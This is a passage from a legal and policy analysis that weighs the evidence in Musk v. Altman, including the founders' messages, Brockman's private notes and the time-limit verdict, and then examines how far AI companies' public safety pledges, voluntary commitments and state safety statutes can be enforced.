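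Written reasons are a weaker safeguard than lawyers tend to assume. They let an appeal court see whether the judge dealt with an awkward document, which mattered in *Simetra* and *Kogan*. But by the time a judge writes them, the evidence may already seem to point one way. In the coherence experiments, students who expected to explain the case to someone else shifted their view of the evidence as much as the others did. Simon (2004) argues in *A Third View of the Black Box* that a conclusion influences how people see the facts, as well as the reverse, so a fluent judgment may describe the facts as they looked to the judge after the decision.

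A judge's reasons are more useful when they include the best case for the losing side and the evidence that would have changed the result. A judge who tries this may find that the record fits Joel having been sincere about as well as it fits him having been deceitful. Hanna then loses the fraud claim, because she has the burden of proof.

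## How the evidence was weighed in Musk v. Altman

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* had far more evidence than Hanna's three emails, including hundreds of documents, one defendant's private notes among them, and testimony from all four of OpenAI's founders. Few disputes about founding intentions will have a better record. Yet the two sides fought much of the case over a handful of short messages, and the jury did not decide what anyone had promised.

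### What the founders wrote in 2015

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they thought "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities over a very broad range of activities. They wrote at the time that the technology would benefit the public, that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain, and that safety "should be a first-class requirement," according to the judge's order of January 15, 2026, reprinted on FindLaw.

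In its motion asking the judge to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) quotes its certificate of incorporation, which says the nonprofit would seek to open-source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable." The words "when applicable" would let it keep some technology closed. Neither that clause nor the one about private gain mentions a for-profit subsidiary.

Musk had better evidence in his private messages. Law360 describes texts from 2015 in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. This answered Musk's concern, but the exchange contains no term that a court could apply, such as "never" or "no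 for-profit subsidiary".

Musk then gave about $38 million, more than 25% of the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent between September 2016 and September 2020.

### The messages of autumn 2017

By 2017 the founders had realized that donations would not pay for AGI, and Musk joined them in discussing a for-profit company. According to Local News Matters, one plan would have given him a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each. The founders could not agree on how much control he should have, and on September 20 he sent the others an ultimatum: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup.

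Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman said through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who also worked for Musk, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure." Altman told her that he was happy to keep it too.

Brockman also wrote notes to himself. On November 6, after talking to Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end." After a meeting with Musk that day, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him." Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions." Yet in January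 2018 he still told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

| Document | Promise | Intention to keep it | Reliance | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's email, September 20 | Only what he wanted the others to promise | None | He made further money depend on a commitment | He already suspected that he was funding a startup |
| Altman's reply, September 21 | A feeling, but in answer to a demand for commitment | Little on its own | It could have reassured Musk | It could have calmed his suspicion |
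| Messages through Zilis | A wish to continue, reported second-hand | Little on their own | The same | The same |
| Brockman's notes, November | None, since they were private | The best evidence, but mainly about Brockman in November | None | None, because Musk got them only through the lawsuit |
| Brockman's assurance, January 2018 | To try, not to succeed | Doubtful when read with the notes | Musk kept paying the rent | It could have calmed his suspicion |

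OpenAI argued that Altman's "enthusiastic" email was at best an expression of how he felt at the time. Musk's side could answer that, in reply to an ultimatum, it sounds like a yes. At an early stage of the case, Gonzalez Rogers called whether these messages were binding promises a "toss-up", and that seems about right. Altman did not say how long any commitment would last. Musk's demand was also unclear, because "a firm commitment to stay" could mean that the others should not leave, or that OpenAI should never change its structure. Musk and the others had just spent weeks negotiating a for-profit company together, so they had reason to be more explicit.

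Brockman's notes are the kind of evidence of intention that Hanna would want, but they have limits. He wrote them about six weeks after Altman's email, and "we" most naturally means Brockman and Sutskever, who had just been talking. The notes are therefore weak evidence of what Altman meant in September. They are stronger evidence against Brockman, though they can also be read as him working out what he could not honestly say. By his own record, he and his colleagues told Musk that day only that they wanted to get better results and raise funds in the nonprofit.

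In its discussion of fraud, the judge's order described the notes less cautiously. It has Brockman unable to claim to be committed because that would be "a lie", while in the note the claim would be a lie if they switched within three months. The judge could fairly read it that way because at that stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in Musk's favor, which a juror would not have had to do.

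The January assurance is harder for Brockman to explain. In November he "truly" wanted a for-profit, but two months later he promised to try to avoid one. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted both the nonprofit's reputation and the money, which would fit his remark to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground." On this record, I think mixed motives are more likely than a settled plan to deceive, but a jury could reasonably have found otherwise.

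OpenAI's strongest argument was about reliance. It said Musk had stopped his quarterly payments in August 2017, a month before the ultimatum. After he left the board in February 2018, he paid only rent, which made up just under $10 million of the $38 million he gave in total. So even if the assurances were lies, they could have induced only about a quarter of his giving.

### What Musk learned after he left

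Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, and said he would continue to donate and advise. OpenAI then moved quickly on its plans for a for-profit. In March, Altman described a new commercial venture to Microsoft, whose chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal email whether the big donors knew about it. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back." The email is useful evidence for Musk because Scott had no quarrel with anyone and was describing how the arrangement looked to an informed outsider, but he was guessing about the donors' terms.

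The table sets out what Musk received or wrote himself, alongside the dates that turned out to matter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31, 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, a for-profit company. Musk does not reply |
| March 6, 2019 | Altman sends a draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company. Musk does not reply |
| March 11, 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP. Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
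| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft", and makes his last rent payment |
| **August 5, 2021** | **Cutoff for the charitable trust claim** |
| **August 5, 2022** | **Cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| Late 2022 | Musk, by his own account, concludes that the others are betraying their promise |
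| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that these messages hid the important parts. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share only in returns above it. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk either fact. Musk could therefore have known that the for-profit existed without knowing how much of OpenAI it had taken over.

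Musk's 2020 comments are a bigger problem for him. He said he had made his gifts on two terms, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. When he heard that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open." By his own account of the deal, one of the two terms looked broken, and he said so publicly almost a year before the first cutoff.

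### Why the judge sent it to trial

Musk and his AI company, xAI, had brought 26 causes of action, most of which did not reach trial. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract. In October 2025, she required Musk to choose between his implied contract and unjust enrichment claims, and he kept unjust enrichment. So when the jury began hearing testimony, no contract claim remained based on the alleged "founding agreement", which had been the center of the original lawsuit.

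OpenAI then asked the judge to reject the remaining claims due for the first trial: charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. It argued, among other things, that Musk had not given OpenAI any cash. He had paid through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that collected donations while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may advise the fund on where to send it. OpenAI said that giving through these intermediaries had ended Musk's legal interest in the money. It relied on *Pinkert*, in which a donor unsuccessfully sued his fund over its fees.

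She rejected the argument. Pinkert had complained about how the fund charged its fees, while Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received his money over the terms of his gift. Musk had exercised his right to advise, and neither side could name a time when an intermediary had failed to pass on his money. She thought a ruling for OpenAI would leave many charitable gifts without effective enforcement. She also held that Musk could sue both as the person who created the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in enforcing it.

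The judge left it for trial to decide whether Musk had created a trust. OpenAI pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to them and did not object. It also argued that his two supposed conditions merely repeated its public mission, to which every donation is subject. The judge rejected this second argument and found a real dispute about whether Musk had attached the conditions to his donations.

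The judge used similar reasoning on fraud. Altman's and Brockman's assurances could count as statements of fact about OpenAI's structure, and their late date affected damages or the time limit, not whether they were false. Musk had testified in a deposition that by 2017 he suspected he was being "swindled", and OpenAI argued this proved he never believed the assurances. The judge thought it inconclusive, because he had also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was." A fact-finder would have to decide which answer better described his beliefs in 2017. Both answers were recollections given years later, but his email from the time about being a fool gives the suspicion some support.

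At a hearing the week before, the judge had said that a jury must decide whether Altman promised at the founding that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The jury never reached that question. By the time the judge instructed the jurors, the fraud claim was gone and only three claims remained: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

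This changed the value of the evidence. Brockman's private intentions had been central to proving fraud, but a charitable trust depends on what the donor expressed when giving. Musk could still use the notes to attack Brockman's credibility and to argue that Brockman had profited unjustly, but they could not show what Musk had told anyone in 2015.

### Whom the jurors would believe

Before the trial, the judge split the case into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported. The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days.

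Musk testified first. According to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), he said his view of his co-founders changed in three phases, from excitement to a loss of confidence and then, in late 2022, to the thought, "wait a second, these guys are betraying their promise." William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked him about emails he had written before the founding on whether a standard for-profit company would be better. Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me." When he would not give a simple answer, the judge asked him whether OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in December 2015, and he said yes.

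The Ringer (2026) noted that Musk's three phases fitted the time limits very conveniently, and they conflicted with his old tweets and emails. That doesn't mean he was lying. People tend to misremember their past opinions, and someone who has told the story for two years of litigation may sincerely remember a clear moment of realization. But because memory is unreliable in this way, jurors had good grounds to rely on what he wrote at the time.

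The Ringer also quotes an informal count of 150 to 200 answers such as "I don't recall" during the trial, nearly all on Musk's side. After eight or nine years, many of those answers may have been honest. They still hurt the party with the burden of proof, because a witness who cannot remember a conversation cannot help prove what anyone said in it.

The following Monday, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about his own notes and showed the jury the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman said that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Under Molo's questioning, he confirmed that his stake in the company was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Molo then asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

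It was probably Molo's best moment, and Brockman's $30 billion stake was relevant to whether he had been unjustly enriched. The stake is much weaker evidence of what he intended in 2017. He wrote the line while all four founders, including Musk, were negotiating a for-profit company, and in the same notes he worried about what "Elon's terms" would do to "the economics." The judge's order dates the note to September 2017, but Local News Matters dates it to August, so he may have written it before Musk's ultimatum. The stake makes the note look like the start of a plan, but nobody in 2017 could have known what OpenAI would be worth.

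Altman testified on May 12. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in ..." An honest witness would have to admit this as readily as a dishonest one, so the answer is almost worthless as evidence. Altman also agreed that he had heard people call him a liar. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios) reports that Molo also used testimony from Sutskever and two other former OpenAI insiders, Mira Murati and Helen Toner, to attack Altman's honesty. If Altman misled colleagues in later years, jurors might reasonably trust him less, but this was indirect evidence about a message from 2017.

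OpenAI attacked Musk in much the same way. Its lawyers used private messages to portray him as power-hungry and argued that he was suing a competitor out of jealousy. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. The commercial motive is plausible, since Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued the next year, but it would not show what the founders had promised him. The messages about Zilis mattered more, because they appeared to show that she had kept him informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left.

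The judge kept some evidence from the jury. OpenAI wanted to use a text that Musk allegedly sent Brockman two days before the trial, warning that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America." The judge refused because OpenAI should have asked Musk about it while he was on the stand. She also repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, not about whether AI damages humanity.

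In the second week of the trial, the judge remarked that the case came down to which witnesses the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Its reporter had not seen a conclusive document by then. The judge's remark was fair on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, but the question that decided the case depended much less on whom the jurors believed.

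### A verdict about a date

The jurors began deliberating on the morning of Monday, May 18, and in under two hours all nine agreed that Musk had sued too late. While they were out, the judge heard evidence on remedies, including testimony from Musk's damages expert, who had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains that jurors were instructed to treat a claim as too late if Musk knew, or should have known, of it before its cutoff. The cutoffs in the table come from time limits of three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Microsoft was added to the case later, so its cutoff was November 14, 2021. Daily Journal reported that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

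Molo had tried to separate the 2023 Microsoft deal from everything before it, telling jurors it was a "horse of a different color." The deal increased Microsoft's share of the profits and its rights to the technology, and Musk said the two earlier deals had not troubled him. The defendants' argument was also awkward, because they told the jury both that they had done nothing wrong and that Musk should have noticed any wrongdoing years earlier.

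The jurors were in effect deciding what Musk knew, or what a reasonable person with his information would have realized. They did not have to find that he was lying about late 2022, because "should have known" is enough. They could also rely almost entirely on documents. Musk had received the term sheet and the draft announcement, and had commented on the news. He knew how to reach Altman, and Zilis was on the board. A reasonable donor who thought Microsoft had captured his charity would at least have asked what had happened to its assets.

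I think the verdict was sound on that evidence, though it was not inevitable. In January, the judge had thought the question needed a trial. Before the verdict, Local News Matters asked three AI chatbots to predict the jury's answers, giving them the jury instructions, the verdict form and its own 33 articles on the case. Perplexity predicted that all the claims would fail as too late. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT predicted that the claims against OpenAI were in time, and that Musk would win at least some of them. The chatbots had journalists' summaries rather than the exhibits, so their predictions are only weak evidence that a reader of the story could reach a different answer.

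Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. "I think there is a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, adding that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot." This was consistent with her refusal to dismiss them in January, when she had to assume that a fact-finder might accept Musk's version wherever the evidence allowed it. In May she could weigh the evidence herself.

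Both sides claimed more from the verdict than the jurors had found. Savitt told reporters that it was "a substantive one" and that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts." Musk posted that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" But The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form contained answers only to the questions about time limits. The jurors made no finding about what the founders promised, why Musk waited, or whether Musk's accusation was true. They also never considered OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire away its staff.

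### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He called the judge a "terrible activist" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on May 26 that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal. Press reports through July 10 mention the plan but no filed appeal, so it is unclear as of December 2026 whether the Ninth Circuit has the case.

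Musk may have had to wait to appeal. A party in federal court can usually appeal only after the trial judge has finished with the whole case, and the judge had postponed his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to a second phase. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported on July 10 that he had won an order that could lead to a hearing on those claims, although the judge had been skeptical of them.

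Any appeal would be difficult. The jury's advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026), so the appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. They would overturn her finding about what Musk knew only if it was clearly wrong, and she suggested after the verdict that this would be hard to achieve (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk would have a better chance if he argued that she made a legal error, because appeal judges consider legal questions afresh. He could argue, for instance, that the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own time limit. If that succeeded, a new fact-finder might have to decide what the founders promised in 2015 from memories more than a decade old.

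## Enforcing informal safety pledges by AI founders and companies

Musk had emails addressed to him personally, had given $38 million and could pay for a three-week trial, but he still lost because he sued too late. People who think an AI company is breaking a safety pledge usually have none of these advantages, because companies make most such pledges to the public. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concluded that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance norms. Who else could enforce a pledge depends mainly on its form.

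| Form | Example | Who could enforce it | What they would have to prove | Would memory or private intention matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurance | Altman's 2017 messages to Musk | The person who received it and relied on it | The words, what a reasonable listener would have understood, and reliance | Memory, if it was spoken; intention, for fraud |
| Public statement | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general; occasionally someone who relied on it | That it misled ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them | Seldom, unless someone sues for fraud |
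| Published company policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The same, plus a state attorney general if the policy is one that a statute requires | That the company broke the policy or misdescribed its compliance | Seldom, though a company may plead good faith |
| Voluntary commitment to a government | The White House Accord of 2026 | Nobody directly; the FTC or a state if the company's claims about it are deceptive | The same as for a public statement | Seldom |
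| Statute or agreement with a regulator | OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to California | The regulator, usually an attorney general | A breach of the written terms | Rarely |

Memory and private intention matter most when a pledge was a private assurance, because the judge or jury may have little evidence besides two people's accounts. The other pledges are in writing, so the hard questions are what their words require and whether anyone can sue to enforce them.

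The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a commentary from the week when seven AI companies made commitments at the White House, argues that this power covers voluntary pledges too. The agency considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, and it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' personal data in the United States. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers.

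Safe Harbor claims were easier to enforce than most safety pledges. The companies said they were currently complying, and the FTC could check whether that was true. Safety pledges are mostly about the future, so a company that breaks one can say that its plans changed.

The FTC has also been using its power over AI companies narrowly. It still pursues false claims about AI products but has drawn back from restricting the products themselves, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). In the cases DiResta describes, companies had exaggerated how well a program detected AI-written text or how much buyers could earn with AI software. None involved a pledge about catastrophic risk. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the latest safety deadlines with AI companies, according to *White House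 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). That role could make him keener to see the companies meet the deadlines, or less willing to accuse them of deception.

### Why most claims would fail

Many pledges are too vague for a court to tell whether they were broken. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when this might apply. Although the example includes a probability and a time frame, OpenAI would be the one estimating a rival's chances and judging its values. Blue could not enforce a £15 million promise that had no deadline, and a court would find OpenAI's commitment at least as hard to apply.

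Other statements are sales talk, which lawyers call puffery. Nobody can prove that "safety is our top priority" is false, and courts assume that a reasonable listener would not rely on it. Specific details can turn a boast into a promise, as the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company's advertised £1,000 bank deposit did.

A company can also say explicitly that a commitment is voluntary. This usually defeats a contract claim, because a contract requires the parties to show that they intend to be bound. President Trump called the 2026 Accord "morally binding", which is close to conceding that it isn't legally binding. But calling a commitment voluntary gives much less protection to a company that falsely claims to be keeping it.

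Someone must also have relied on the pledge and lost something as a result. Most people who read a safety pledge do nothing because of it. Exceptions include donors and researchers who take jobs at the company. Investors could become the most important group if AI companies sell shares to the public. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Buyers of newly listed shares can generally sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company knew it was false. They usually have to prove that the company knew or was reckless if the statement appeared elsewhere, such as in a blog post, so private intention matters again in those cases.

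A safety pledge is often meant to protect everyone, but a member of the public normally cannot sue merely because a company broke a public promise. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who decide whether to act.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning computing power, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it had never received anything close to 20 percent (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

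OpenAI's pledge is public and dated, so nobody has to recall it from memory, but its meaning is less clear than it looks. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and nearly all of the pledged amount in the fourth.

For example, suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year. The table shows what the team should have received by the time OpenAI disbanded it about ten months later.

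| Reading of the pledge | Units due per year at first | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of capacity every year | 20 | 17 |
| 5 percent of capacity every year | 5 | 4 |
| 1 or 2 percent a year, with the bulk in year four | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team's actual share was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. At that rate it would have received about 1 to 2 units, which would break the pledge under the first two readings but keep it under the third. The result also depends on which total the percentage refers to. If OpenAI's total capacity had doubled after the announcement, 2 percent of the new total would be 4 units a year, nearly enough to keep the pledge under the second reading.

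A court applying the objective test would probably reject the third reading. OpenAI made the pledge to signal that it was serious, and a reasonable reader would not have expected it to hold back nearly all the computing power until the fourth year. OpenAI could still argue that it had committed the computing power to a problem rather than a particular team, that its other safety research counts, and that the four years do not end until July 2027.

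A court could determine how much computing power the team received mostly from OpenAI's records of its quarterly computing budgets and of the team's extra requests, which executives turned down. Those records would be better evidence of the total than Kahn's six anonymous sources, who may have formed their view of it from the same conversations, though the sources would know firsthand whether OpenAI had refused their own requests.

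Fraud would also require proof that OpenAI did not intend to keep the pledge when it made it. Five of Kahn's six sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Altman. This fits a sincere promise that OpenAI later abandoned. But the sixth said that the problems had existed from the start, which is more consistent with a promise that nobody planned to keep, though it also fits a company that announced a number before working out how to supply it. The best evidence would be OpenAI's computing budget from around the time of the announcement. If nobody had set aside computing power for the pledge or discussed doing so, the inference of fraud would be much stronger.

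Even with good evidence, it is hard to find someone who could bring a claim. The public gave OpenAI nothing in return for the pledge. A researcher who left another job to join the team would have the best claim, much like Lazar's against Rykoff-Sexton. But Lazar lost income, while a researcher whom OpenAI paid in full lost mainly the chance to do the work, which is hard to value in money. The FTC would have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot by how its maker divides its computing power.

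California's three-year time limit for fraud claims would probably expire in May 2027, two months before the end of the four years covered by the pledge, because anyone who read Kahn's article in May 2024 had reason to ask whether the pledge had been sincere.

### How far companies kept their commitments to governments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the announcement contained no way of enforcing them. The commitments about particular models also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

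Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

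These scores are only a rough guide to who kept their word. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, so a company may have scored low because it kept information private. High marks can also be misleading. Many companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and audio because they did not make any. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed the test on empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection passed. The computing pledge was not one of the eight commitments, so breaking it would not have directly lowered OpenAI's score.

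The most useful result for a court is that two researchers, scoring each company on each test independently, disagreed in 117 of 480 cases, or 24 percent. Two people guessing would have disagreed about half the time. Wang and her co-authors blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. If two specialists with the same documents cannot agree on whether a company complied, a claimant will struggle to prove that it did not.

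At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made more specific commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories it names. Publishing a framework was one of the few commitments that anyone could check without inside information.

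Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores measure how much each company promised, not whether it kept its promises. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

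The frameworks leave companies wide discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their own policies.

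### Policies that companies can rewrite

A company can also change its policy. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment of its models whenever their abilities outran its safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to such frameworks, traces how that commitment weakened. Version 2.0 replaced it with a commitment to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and allowed executives to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in certain circumstances until a security standard was in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the unilateral pause and said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

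Anthropic announced that change openly. In the same version, it less openly dropped a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances. The accompanying post mentioned the removal of hard unilateral commitments in general but not this one, so a reader would have had to compare the two versions to notice.

When a company openly revises its safety policy, the policy becomes weak evidence of what the company will do next year, although the revision is not dishonest and companies should be able to correct mistakes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions and finds that AI labs' voluntary commitments fail on four and are strained on the other two. This is partly because companies revise the commitments on their own, and because when one lab relaxes its standards, its rivals have an incentive to follow.

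When a company weakens a pledge over time, its original intention is hard to judge. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the pause commitment might feel deceived by its removal. But the company kept the commitment in some form for years and explained why it was dropping it, which looks like a change of mind.

### Statutes that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these policies enforceable. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

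The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework or how it manages catastrophic risk. This provision is the most promising because whether a company told the truth is a clearer question than what it should have done. For example, if a company wrote "we tested this model as our framework requires", a court can check whether it did. The statute exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The person who approved the statement might therefore have to testify about what they believed, but an honest belief is not enough if it was unreasonable.

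New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, prohibits false or materially misleading statements, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws do not cover everything a company promises. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in that policy, the state could not fine it for violating its framework, but the state could still act if Anthropic had made a materially false statement about what it was doing.

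### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Musk signed for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI, four months after they had faced each other in court.

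*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed that they should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a set of deadlines. The third column of the table below lists the evidence an outsider would need.

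| Deadline | Commitment | What would show that a company had met it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Names, authority and budget; a new title for existing staff might be enough to claim success |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published document |
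| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards themselves, which the company may keep private |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Almost nothing, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it |

Stan points out that the text sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire one on December 31 and comply for years without receiving a report. The dates are still an improvement, since a journalist will be able to ask all six companies on January 1 who their auditor is.

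### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI has made much firmer promises to two state governments. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan, and the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The new business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

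The main safety terms are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the corporation's mission.

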